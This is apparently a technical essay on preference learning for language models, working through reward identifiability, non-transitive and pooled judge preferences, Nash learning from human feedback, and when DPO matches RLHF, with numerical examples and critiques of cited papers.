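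They instead asked five people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This suggests that the amounts carry extra information, but the first model had an advantage because it was trained on the quantity it had to predict.

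Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost unconstrained once the environment changes. Suppose an action leads equally often to two outcomes. Rewards of 10 and −10 for these outcomes explain a demonstrator's behaviour as well as 0 and 0, since both pairs average zero. If the first outcome later occurs 90% of the time, the action is worth 8 under the first pair and 0 under the second. Preference data are less exposed to this problem because noisy comparisons between the two outcomes would distinguish the pairs. But comparisons don't constrain the reward in states that were unreachable in training. Similarly, a language model's reward on a new kind of prompt depends on how the network generalises, which the developer can check only by collecting new comparisons.

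### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes or no answer. It fails a dataset if two fitting rewards lead to different results, even when the difference is trivial. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the difference instead. They collect all the rewards consistent with the data into a feasible set R. For a given use, let L(r, a) be the loss from choosing a if r is the true reward. Their robust choice is the a that minimises

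max over r in R of L(r, a).

The minimum value is also a guarantee, because the true loss can't exceed it if the true reward is in R.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences across all feasible rewards and returns their midpoint, so the worst possible error is half the distance between them.

In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, a simulated person named Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers one route past these objects to another. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, which could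 give an error of up to 1.64.

Halving the error is an improvement, but the range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which route Alice prefers. The guarantee also requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. In the French example, k can be any number, so every estimate of the reward gap between E and A has an unlimited worst-case error. If the developer can justify limiting k to between −3 and 3, the robust estimate is 0, with an error of at most 3. Even then, a few comparisons between the languages would probably be more useful than a better algorithm.

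## When no single reward fits the preferences

Comparisons can determine a reward only if some reward fits them, and reasonable judges can have preferences that no reward fits. Suppose a judge compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three. Three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone. The judge then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A reward that fits these choices would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

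### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences is from fitting a reward. Fix a prompt and write f*(y, y') for the log-odds of y over y'. The curl of three responses is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle they form:

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁).

The triangle-curl, I, is the squared curl averaged over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from the source. If A, B and C have rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4, the curl from C to B to A and back to C is ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 4 = 0.

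The triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. The proof has two directions.

1. If a reward exists, each log-odds is a difference between two rewards. Around a triangle, every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.
2. If every curl is zero, pick any response y₀ and define r(y) = f*(y, y₀). The curl of y, y' and y₀ gives f*(y, y') + f*(y', y₀) + f*(y₀, y) = 0. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so this rearranges to f*(y, y') = r(y) − r(y').

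Checking triangles is therefore enough, without testing longer cycles. The theorem applies only when the log-odds are finite, so it does not cover a judge who always gives the same verdict on a pair.

### Bounds on the excess risk

A developer who fits a reward to such preferences can't reach the lowest possible logistic loss. Let s*(y) be the average log-odds of y against a random response from the source. Wills and colleagues prove that, for any class of rewards, such as those a given neural network can compute,

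lowest excess risk in the class ≤ D/8 + I/24.

D is the smallest average squared gap between the reward differences of any member of the class and those of s*. The term I/24 comes from the following steps.

1. The second derivative of the expected logistic loss is at most 1/4, so a prediction that misses the true log-odds by e has an excess loss of at most e²/8.
2. The differences in s* leave a remainder, R(y, y') = f*(y, y') − [s*(y) − s*(y')]. For any fixed y, this remainder averages zero over random opponents.
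3. Reward differences cancel around a triangle, so the curl is the sum of three remainders. When we square the sum and average, the products of different remainders vanish because of step 2. The triangle-curl is therefore three times the average squared remainder.
4. The reward s* thus has an excess risk of at most (1/8) × (I/3), or I/24.

If all the true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ, the excess risk of every reward in the class is also bounded below by δ²I/6.

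A larger network can approximate s* more closely, which shrinks D, but it doesn't change I, which depends only on the judges and the source of responses. A restricted policy class can cause a separate misfit, even when a reward fits the preferences perfectly.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and the source draws the three responses equally often. Each log-odds around the cycle is ln(7/3), or 0.847, so their sum, the curl, is 2.54 and its square is 6.46. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero if any two are the same. The triangle-curl is therefore 6.46 × 2/9 = 1.44, which gives an upper bound of 0.060.

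We can also solve this case exactly. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the preferences unchanged, so if a reward minimises the loss, the two rewards made by rotating its values among the responses do too. The loss is convex, so the average of the three does at least as well, and that average gives every response the same reward. The best reward therefore predicts a preference probability of 0.5 for every pair. Its excess loss is 0.082 when the two responses differ, which happens two thirds of the time, so the excess risk is 0.055.

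With δ just under 0.3, the lower bound is only 0.022. The proof by Wills and colleagues supports a stronger factor, δ(1 − δ)/6, which they weaken to δ²/6. The stronger factor raises the lower bound for this cycle to 0.050, close to the upper bound.

With a constant reward, RLHF and DPO would both return the reference model unchanged, even though the judges have fairly strong preferences on every pair. A reward that ranks A above B above C would be more accurate. On pairs of different responses, it agrees with the judges 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for ties. The earlier guarantee that minimising logistic loss also maximises accuracy applies to unrestricted predictors, the best of which is 70% accurate here.

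### A violation without a cycle

Preferences can have a consistent order and still fit no reward. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. As Zhang and Ranganath's example showed, A must then beat C with probability 0.778 under the Bradley–Terry model. If A instead beats C with probability 0.65, the order A, B, C still agrees with every majority, but no reward fits because the curl is nonzero (0.405 + 0.847 − 0.619 ≈ 0.634).

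With equal sampling, the best reward has an excess risk of 0.0034, about a sixteenth of the excess risk in the cycle. The upper bound is 0.0037. The fitted reward also ranks the responses correctly, so a developer who only wants to pick the best response loses nothing. However, the KL-regularised objective uses the sizes of the reward gaps, and those are wrong.

A developer would need about 130 judgments on each of the three pairs for this curl to reach twice its standard error. A typical preference dataset contains no complete triangles because each response appears in only one comparison. Wills and colleagues leave building a practical estimator to future work.

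### The KL projection of the preferences

Pukdee and colleagues show what fitting returns when no reward is exact. They rewrite the expected logistic loss as a constant plus a multiple of

E[KL(η ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')))],

which is the coin divergence from the proof of the calibration inequality, averaged over the comparison distribution. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry preferences nearest to the judge's, giving most weight to the pairs that judges see most often. This is the KL projection of the preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family. Squared loss on the log-odds would give a slightly different projection.

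When no reward fits the preferences, the weights determine which errors remain, as the table shows for the consistent order. The weights don't affect the result if a reward fits exactly, because the divergence can then be zero on every pair.

| Pair | Judge's probability | Fit with all pairs shown equally often | Fit with A and C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.600 |
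| B over C | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.700 |
| A over C | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.778 |

In the 0.7 cycle, the weights can determine which response ranks first. Suppose 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% are between B and C, and 10% are between C and A. The fitted reward ranks A first and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.71, although C beats A 70% of the time. The developer could have put B or C first by making a different pair rare. Collecting more verdicts in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in a ranking that depends on those proportions.

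Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with 16 responses and a small neural network. They started with preferences that a reward fitted exactly, then changed them so that no reward fitted but the projection stayed the same. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the pairwise probabilities was 0.069 when the Bradley–Terry model was valid and 0.102 when it was not. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 0.028 and 0.066.

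The fitted reward came about equally close to the projection in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.098 and 0.073 at the largest sample size. The extra error in the probabilities therefore comes from the model's form, not from slower learning. A developer who checked only whether the reward had converged would miss this extra error.

### Pooled judges

Each judge may have an exact reward even if the pooled verdicts do not. Suppose 55% of judges favour A over B by 3 reward units, and 45% favour B over A by 4. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model. The pooled probability that A wins is

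0.55 × σ(3) + 0.45 × σ(−4) = 0.532.

As in the earlier case of users who disagree, a fitted reward therefore ranks A higher, although B's mean reward is 0.15 units higher. The logistic function flattens for large gaps, so raising a gap from 3 to 4 adds less than 0.03 to the probability of winning.

Adding a third response shows that pooling also breaks the model. Suppose both groups place C halfway between A and B.

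| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the 55% group | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reward for the 45% group | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean reward | 1.650 | 1.725 | 1.800 |

In the pooled verdicts, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 0.503. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict that A beats B with probability 0.507, but the true probability is 0.532. The pooled order is A, C, B, the reverse of the order by mean reward.

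Pooling can also create cycles, but only up to a limit. If each judge's choices come from a reward plus random errors, then for each draw of the errors, at most two of these can hold: A above B, B above C, and C above A. The three probabilities around the cycle therefore add up to at most 2, for one judge or for any mixture. The 0.7 cycle adds up to 2.1, so at least some of the judges must be inconsistent themselves, like the one who counts criteria.

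### Hidden context and Borda counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a judge's verdict but isn't an input to the reward. Examples include the judge's identity, differences in the instructions given to judges, facts that only the judge can see, and passing moods. They show that a Bradley–Terry fit aggregates over hidden context using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

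The proof is short if every pair is equally common and each response can have its own reward. At the minimum of the logistic loss, its derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which means that

sum over y' of σ(r(y) − r(y')) = sum over y' of η(y, y').

So each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. In the earlier example with a consistent order, A's fitted probabilities of 0.552 and 0.698 sum to 1.25, as do the true values of 0.6 and 0.65.

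Borda counts can disagree with majorities. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A's Borda count is 1.02 and B's is 1.48, so the fitted reward ranks B first even though A wins a majority of comparisons against each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the majority in every pair favours the response with the higher mean utility.

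Borda counts also give judges a reason to lie. If the 51% who prefer A to B all falsely reported preferring C to B, B's total would fall below 1 and A would come first. A contractor who labels a tiny part of a large dataset has little influence, but an organised group might have much more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the fitted reward generally ranks responses by their mean utility if hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution to every response's utility. That assumption seems plausible for careless mistakes, but much less so for disagreements about values, which tend to concentrate on particular responses. In one of their examples, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less,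 which greatly harms the minority who need it.

No algorithm can always recover the order of mean utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because populations with opposite orders can produce the same data. A's 53.2% share of the pooled verdicts against B could come from the two groups above, in which case B has the higher mean utility, or from identical judges who all favour A by 0.128 units, in which case A does.

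Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in Anthropic's HH data, where some judges chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They trained reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both.

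Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. A developer can then rank responses by a low percentile of that distribution, which penalises responses that some judges strongly dislike. With one form of the distribution, ranking by the first percentile cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both. The researchers tested these reward models in 2023 but did not train a chatbot on the new scores. Using a low percentile deliberately gives more weight to objections, so the method doesn't recover mean utility.

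### Finer representations

A reward model first converts each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the reward from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the excess risk splits exactly into two parts:

- the embedding loss, which is the information that disappears when the representation merges different responses;
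- the agreement cost, which is the remaining gap between the preferences, averaged over merged responses, and those that the reward predicts.

In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. A coarse representation merges two of the responses. Averaging over the merged pair makes every preference probability 1/2, which a constant reward fits perfectly, so the entire excess risk of 0.038 is embedding loss. A fine representation keeps all three responses separate, which reduces the embedding loss to zero. But it also preserves the cycle, which no single reward can fit, so the agreement cost is 0.038.

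Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation becomes finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They observe the same pattern in synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, where total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

However, if a finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, as their theory assumes, a developer can still use any reward that was available before, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. In the example it stays at 0.038. Where the measured total did rise, the likely causes are limits on the allowed rewards, imperfect fitting or too little data. The decomposition still shows that a finer representation can stop helping well before the excess risk reaches zero, which agrees with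 the bounds of Wills and colleagues.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

The pooled example lost only a little mean reward. Yang, with co-authors Gölz and Haghtalab, calculates how bad the loss can become. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where a larger k means more decisive choices. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion (the worst-case ratio of best achievable to actual average utility) below

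d(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. At k = 5, this is 2.53. As k approaches zero it falls to 1, because the logistic function is nearly straight over small gaps.

The proof uses an example with one good response among many mediocre ones. A small minority of users gives the good response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives the good response 0 and everything else a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, the two responses in any comparison are equally likely to win, so no method can find the good response except by luck. At k = 5, its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. With several comparisons from each user, a method could in principle find it from the pattern of one person's answers, but the common voting rules don't use that pattern.

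Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most d(k)², or 6.4 at k = 5. Yang and co-authors show by example that a KL limit can make the distortion exponential in k. In their example, judges rarely compare responses a and b directly, and nearly all the comparisons involve a third response, c. The fitted reward is a weighted projection, so it describes the comparisons with c well but gets a and b in the wrong order. The reference model hardly ever produces c, so the KL limit restricts the trained model to a and b, and it produces the wrong one.

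The example requires a comparison distribution very different from the reference model. Yang and co-authors leave open whether the distortion can be exponential when the reference model supplies the compared responses, as is common. These results also describe worst cases and don't measure how much utility training on a typical dataset loses.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to address these problems is to stop fitting a reward. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the first is preferred, so it can represent cyclic preferences. They treat alignment as a game in which two players each choose a language model, and each player's payoff is their model's win rate against the other's.

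The two players' win rates add up to one, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, at least when the number of responses is finite. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to a different model. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the 0.7 cycle, the equilibrium model answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins with probability (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, and the same holds for B and C. Every other model loses to some opponent more than half the time. For instance, a model that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time.

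With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium is unique, as Horwitz and colleagues note. Each player's best reply solves the familiar KL-regularised objective, with the response's win rate against the opponent as its reward. The equilibrium model therefore satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β).

For the cycle with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 0.1, the solution is about (0.447, 0.239, 0.314). RLHF with equally common pairs would have left the reference model unchanged.

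Nash learning also has the best possible distortion, d(k), for any comparison distribution and any KL limit. The proof by Yang and co-authors relies on the equilibrium model's win rate. Let U be the equilibrium model's average utility and U* the best average utility achievable within the KL limit.

1. The equilibrium model wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the model with utility U*.
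2. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the logistic function limits the amount by which this win rate exceeds one half. It is at most kU/4 − (σ(k) − 1/2)U*.
3. By step 1, this quantity can't be negative. Rearranging gives U*/U ≤ k / (4(σ(k) − 1/2)), which is d(k).

### Objections to the game

Zhang and Ranganath question why alignment should be a constant-sum game, since two models can both be good. They also point out that ordinary win rate is only one possible payoff. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. In equilibrium, C has probability 0.67 if the payoff is ordinary win rate and 0.73 if it is the average log-odds. The preferences don't determine which payoff is right, just as they didn't determine which transformation to use when evaluating a single model.

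An equilibrium also protects against opponents that may never appear. In the 0.7 cycle, the uniform model wins exactly half the time against the reference model, while "always C" wins 54%. By choosing the equilibrium, a developer who only wants to improve on the model now in use gives up those four percentage points for protection against every other possible opponent.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than defining it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes that the preference model is known, and a later analysis learns the model but assumes that it belongs to a finite family. In practice, the model has to predict preferences for pairs that no judge has compared, and it can't use a shared reward to infer them from other comparisons. Like other methods that optimise win rate directly, Nash learning may run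 into the training difficulties described earlier.

Nash learning does not require preferences to fit a reward, but it still uses pooled verdicts. In the example with the two groups of judges, A beats both B and C, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to answer A every time, even though A has the lowest mean reward of the three.

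## When direct preference optimisation recovers the intended model

DPO has no separate reward, so its link to RLHF depends on whether the model's own log-ratios can take the reward's place. Let r be the reward behind the judge's verdicts. The intended model is π*, the KL-regularised target for r. With unlimited verdicts, minimising the DPO loss gives exactly this model under four conditions:

- A Bradley–Terry reward fits the judge's preferences.
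- For each prompt, a chain of compared pairs connects any two responses that the model can produce.
- The model family contains π*.
- The loss has a finite minimum.

The proof is short.

1. As with any logistic loss, the expected DPO loss is a constant plus the average coin divergence between η and the model's predicted preference probability. The divergence is never negative.
2. The family contains π*, whose implicit rewards predict every η exactly, so π* has zero divergence and minimises the loss. Any other minimiser must also have zero divergence on every compared pair, which means its implicit reward gaps equal the true gaps there.
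3. Gaps add along a chain of comparisons. If chains connect all the responses, every gap is right, and the implicit reward is r(x, y) + c(x) for some constant c(x).
4. The minimiser is therefore π₀(y | x) exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β). Only one value of c(x) makes these probabilities sum to one, and it gives π*.

With unlimited verdicts, a finite reward guarantees that the loss reaches its minimum at a finite implicit reward lead. A typical dataset has only one verdict per pair, so the recorded winner has won every time, and the loss can keep falling as the winner's implicit reward lead grows. The next section covers the consequences.

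Unlike the other conditions, the Bradley–Terry condition isn't needed for RLHF and DPO to agree with each other. It is needed for the trained model to match the judge. If no reward fits, but the comparisons cover everything and both the model and the reward network are unrestricted, the two methods still minimise the same loss over the same possible gaps, so they reach the same result. In the earlier example with a consistent order but no exact reward, both would predict that A beats C with probability 0.698, when the true figure is 0.650.

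Every model solves a KL-regularised problem for some reward, so the fact that a DPO model does so doesn't show that its fitted reward is the judge's. If we put the implicit reward β log(π/π₀) into the formula for the target, π₀ cancels and the result is π. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states this as a lemma and adds that the implicit reward matches any reward that generated the model, up to a constant for each prompt. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) accordingly describes the trained model as a by-product of fitting a reward within a restricted class.

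### Missing comparisons

Suppose the developer trains the model in the three-response example at β = 1 on comparisons of A and B only. B beats A with odds of 2 to 1, and the reference model's probability ratio of B to A is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when π(B)/π(A) = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The probability of C does not appear in the loss.

| Model | A | B | C | Loss on A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
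| C stays at its reference probability | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| The intended model | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.637 |
| C takes nearly everything | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.900 | 0.637 |

Adding comparisons of B with C would distinguish these models, whereas more comparisons of A with B would not. No one needs to compare A with C, because under the Bradley–Terry model the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

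The comparisons also leave C's reward undetermined in RLHF, but the reward network must still assign C a reward, and the KL penalty limits how far that reward can shift C's probability. If the network gives C a reward between those of A and B, the RLHF target gives C a probability between 0.154 and 0.267. For that probability to reach 0.9, C's reward would have to exceed A's by 3.9, which would mean predicting that C beats A 98% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the model also sometimes generates C and incurs the KL penalty on it. The DPO loss evaluates log-ratios only on responses in the dataset, so it does not penalise moving probability to C.

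*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a related counterexample by Song and co-authors (2024), in which a model's implicit reward is close to the true reward but the model lies outside the permitted KL distance from the reference model. Song and co-authors argue that DPO needs a limit on π/π₀ over all responses and all models in the family. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it's unclear whether DPO would ever return that model. The reply is fair, because a bad minimiser can exist without training finding it. A network shares its parameters among responses, so training on A and B will also change the probability of C, in a direction that depends on the network and the optimiser.

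### A family that cannot express the target

DPO does not recover the intended model if the model family is too small, even with perfect coverage and an exact Bradley–Terry reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it then returns the KL projection of the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the family can express, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. Unlike the earlier projection, which arose because no reward fitted the judge's preferences, this one arises because the family cannot express the reward that does fit them.

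Their example has three responses, which we can call P, Q and R, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives P, Q and R the probabilities

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / Z, where Z = e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1.

The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards of P, Q and R are βθ, −βθ and 0. Raising the probability of P relative to R therefore lowers that of Q relative to R by the same factor, regardless of how the judge rates Q.

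Now suppose the developer compares only P and R, at β = 10. The true gap is 1, so the loss is lowest at βθ = 1, or θ = 0.1, where the model fits the comparisons perfectly. The probabilities of P, Q and R become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. Q, the best response, has lost probability, P is now the most likely, and the expected reward has fallen to 1.968.

DPO yields a different model when the comparison counts change. Each DPO row below shows the model that minimises the expected loss for one set of counts, and the last row shows the model that maximises the KL-regularised objective within the same family.

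| Method and comparisons | θ | Probability of Q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, P with R only | 0.100 | 0.301 | 1.968 |
| DPO, ten times as many of P with R as of each other pair | 0.040 | 0.320 | 1.987 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.348 | 2.014 |
| DPO, P with Q only | −0.050 | 0.350 | 2.017 |
| DPO, Q with R only | −0.200 | 0.402 | 2.073 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.351 | 2.018 |

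Comparing only Q with R produces the highest expected reward, but it moves the model much too far. With the penalty at β = 10, the resulting model's objective value is 1.941, below the unchanged reference model's 2 and RLHF's 2.009. The projection can therefore err in either direction.

RLHF with an accurate reward can't reduce the expected reward in any family that includes the reference model. The reference model has zero penalty, so the best model's expected reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference model's expected reward. This guarantee requires an accurate reward, though, and comparisons of P with R alone don't determine Q's reward. If the reward network gave Q the same reward as R, RLHF would also move in the wrong direction, to a θ of about 0.05. The second row is therefore a cleaner demonstration than the first, because unlimited verdicts in its proportions determine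 every reward gap. RLHF then gets θ = −0.053 however rare two of the pairs are, while DPO gets 0.040.

How much of this carries over to language models is harder to say. Gopalan and colleagues compare the number of parameters with the number of possible combinations of prompt and response, which is vastly larger, and conclude that the true reward will typically lie outside the family. That seems right. But a large network also has far more parameters than a dataset has comparisons, and may be able to fit all the recorded pairs, so the size of the misfit in practice is an empirical question. Their general results also concern large β, where the model stays so close to the reference model that its log-probabilities are almost linear in its parameters. (In the example, the implicit reward gaps are exactly linear in θ, so the DPO rows need no approximation.)

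### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which starts from the parts of the reward that RLHF ignores. Near the reference model, changing θ in the example can only trade P against Q. If two rewards differ by the same amount on P as on Q, RLHF reaches approximately the same θ with either. For a general family, two rewards lead RLHF to the same solution, in this approximation, when their difference δ satisfies

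E[δ(x, y) ∇ log π₀(y | x)] = 0,

where the average runs over prompts and the reference model's responses, and the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters.

AuxDPO adds an offset δ(x, y) to each implicit reward inside the logistic loss and trains the offsets together with the model, subject to this constraint. The offsets can then represent the part of the true reward that the family cannot. After training, the developer discards them and keeps the model.

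In the example, the constraint says that P and Q have the same offset, a, while R can have a different one, b. The quantities that must match the rewards 2, 3 and 1, up to a constant, are

βθ + a, −βθ + a and b.

The gap between P and Q gives 2βθ = −1, so θ = −0.05 at β = 10. The gap between P and R then gives a − b = 1.5. All three comparisons fit exactly, so the counts no longer affect the answer, and θ is close to RLHF's −0.053. However, with comparisons of P and R alone, the only equation is βθ + a − b = 1, which any θ can satisfy with suitable offsets. AuxDPO relaxes the condition on the model family but depends even more on coverage.

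Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with 50 comparisons of P with R and 5 of each other pair. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50, with expected rewards of 1.895 and 2.199 on the scale used here. These values of θ correspond to β = 1, where the local approximation is poor. The exact RLHF solution at β = 1 is θ = −0.995, with an expected reward of 2.418. AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half way to the exact solution. This is consistent with the AuxDPO theorem, which covers only large β.

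### AuxDPO on language models

In their language-model experiments, Gopalan and colleagues gave each record its own two offsets, one for the winner and one for the loser. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench v2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. For in-domain runs, they trained on 80% of a test set and evaluated on the rest. For out-of-domain runs, they trained on UltraFeedback.

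With Llama 3.1 8B, they scored the answers that the model generated to MMLU-Pro questions.

| Training | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

Out of domain, DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten listed subjects, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. AuxDPO also improved on DPO's ranking accuracy for all three models on both test sets, in and out of domain, sometimes by a lot. On RewardBench v2 out of domain, DPO made Qwen3 0.6B 8.2% worse than its starting point, while AuxDPO made it 18.4% better. IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, beat AuxDPO in one out-of-domain case.

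These large gains aren't strong evidence for the theory. None of the tests includes RLHF, so they can't show that AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution. The constraint also works differently at this scale. It requires the sum of the gradients, weighted by the offsets, to be zero. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, and hence 680,000 offsets, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters. Unless the gradients are linearly dependent, the constraint holds exactly only when every offset is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. In practice, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint loosely within each batch and prevent the offsets from vanishing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra freedom the offsets provide rather than from the geometry.

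A further experiment fits the theory better. When they trained only the last layer, or a small set of added parameters, AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO. Training fewer parameters gives a smaller family of models, where projection errors should be worse. AuxDPO used more memory than DPO, with 82.4 GiB on most of the GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter run, compared with 29.4 GiB for DPO.

### Does the target have to favour the preferred response?

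Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the usual derivation of DPO hides another condition. They say that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF target gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one, for every pair in the dataset. Taking logarithms of the formula for the target, this condition is

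log(π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) > −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β.

It fails when the reference model favours the worse response so strongly that the reward gap, divided by β, can't reverse the ranking.

In the three-response example at β = 2, the target ranks all three pairs the wrong way, so the supposedly necessary condition fails on every pair. The target's implicit reward gaps are still ln 2, ln 2 and ln 4, exactly the judge's log-odds. By the proof at the start of this section, the target alone therefore reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. DPO and RLHF thus have the same solution, and the "only if" half of the theorem is false for judges whose verdicts vary.

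The error is in the second step of the proof. Yang and colleagues take the RLHF target, raise the preferred response relative to the other, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the records in which the preferred response won. Take C against A at β = 2, where C wins 80% of the time, and raise the implicit reward gap by 0.4:

| Records | Share | Loss at the target | Loss after the change |
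|---|---|---|---|
| C wins | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.155 |
| A wins | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.941 |
| Average | | 0.500 | 0.512 |

The loss falls on the records where C wins, as they calculate, but the average loss rises. This step of their proof also doesn't use the assumption that the condition fails, so if the step were valid, it would show that the RLHF target never minimises the DPO loss, which contradicts the other half of their theorem.

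The argument does describe the case where the same response wins every recorded comparison of a pair. The DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite ratio, while the target for a finite reward has a finite ratio. But this divergence occurs whether or not the target ranks the pair correctly, so the condition that matters is that such a minimum exists.

Yang and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix. They say that the algebraic substitution holds whichever response the target favours, and that RLHF also produces a model that prefers the worse response in these cases. They regard that as the best trade-off for RLHF but a hidden failure for DPO. If both methods produce the same model at the same β, it's hard to see why only DPO has failed. The ranking is a property of the KL-regularised objective, and the model at β = 2 is still an improvement by other measures, with a win rate of 0.535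 against the reference model.

They are still right to warn that a falling DPO loss does not show that the model has begun to favour the preferred responses. They use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where a model has improved the ratio of preferred to rejected probability but still favours the rejected response, and argue that DPO can get trapped there because its gradient weakens. The gradient weight on a record does fall. At β = 0.1, for example, a rise of 40 in the log-ratio takes it from 1/2 to about 0.018, leaving out the factor β. But when the target itself lies in that region, a model that stops there may have reached the target rather than become trapped.

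The reference log-ratios of Llama 3 8B Instruct vary widely, with a standard deviation of 46.7, and Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the preference pairs broke their condition at β = 0.1. That percentage depends on the scale of the reward. The average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means that the preferred response wins about 50.5% of the time. Either the judge was almost indifferent between the responses, or the reward was not in log-odds units and the true percentage of pairs that break the condition could be substantially different.

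### Constrained Preference Optimization

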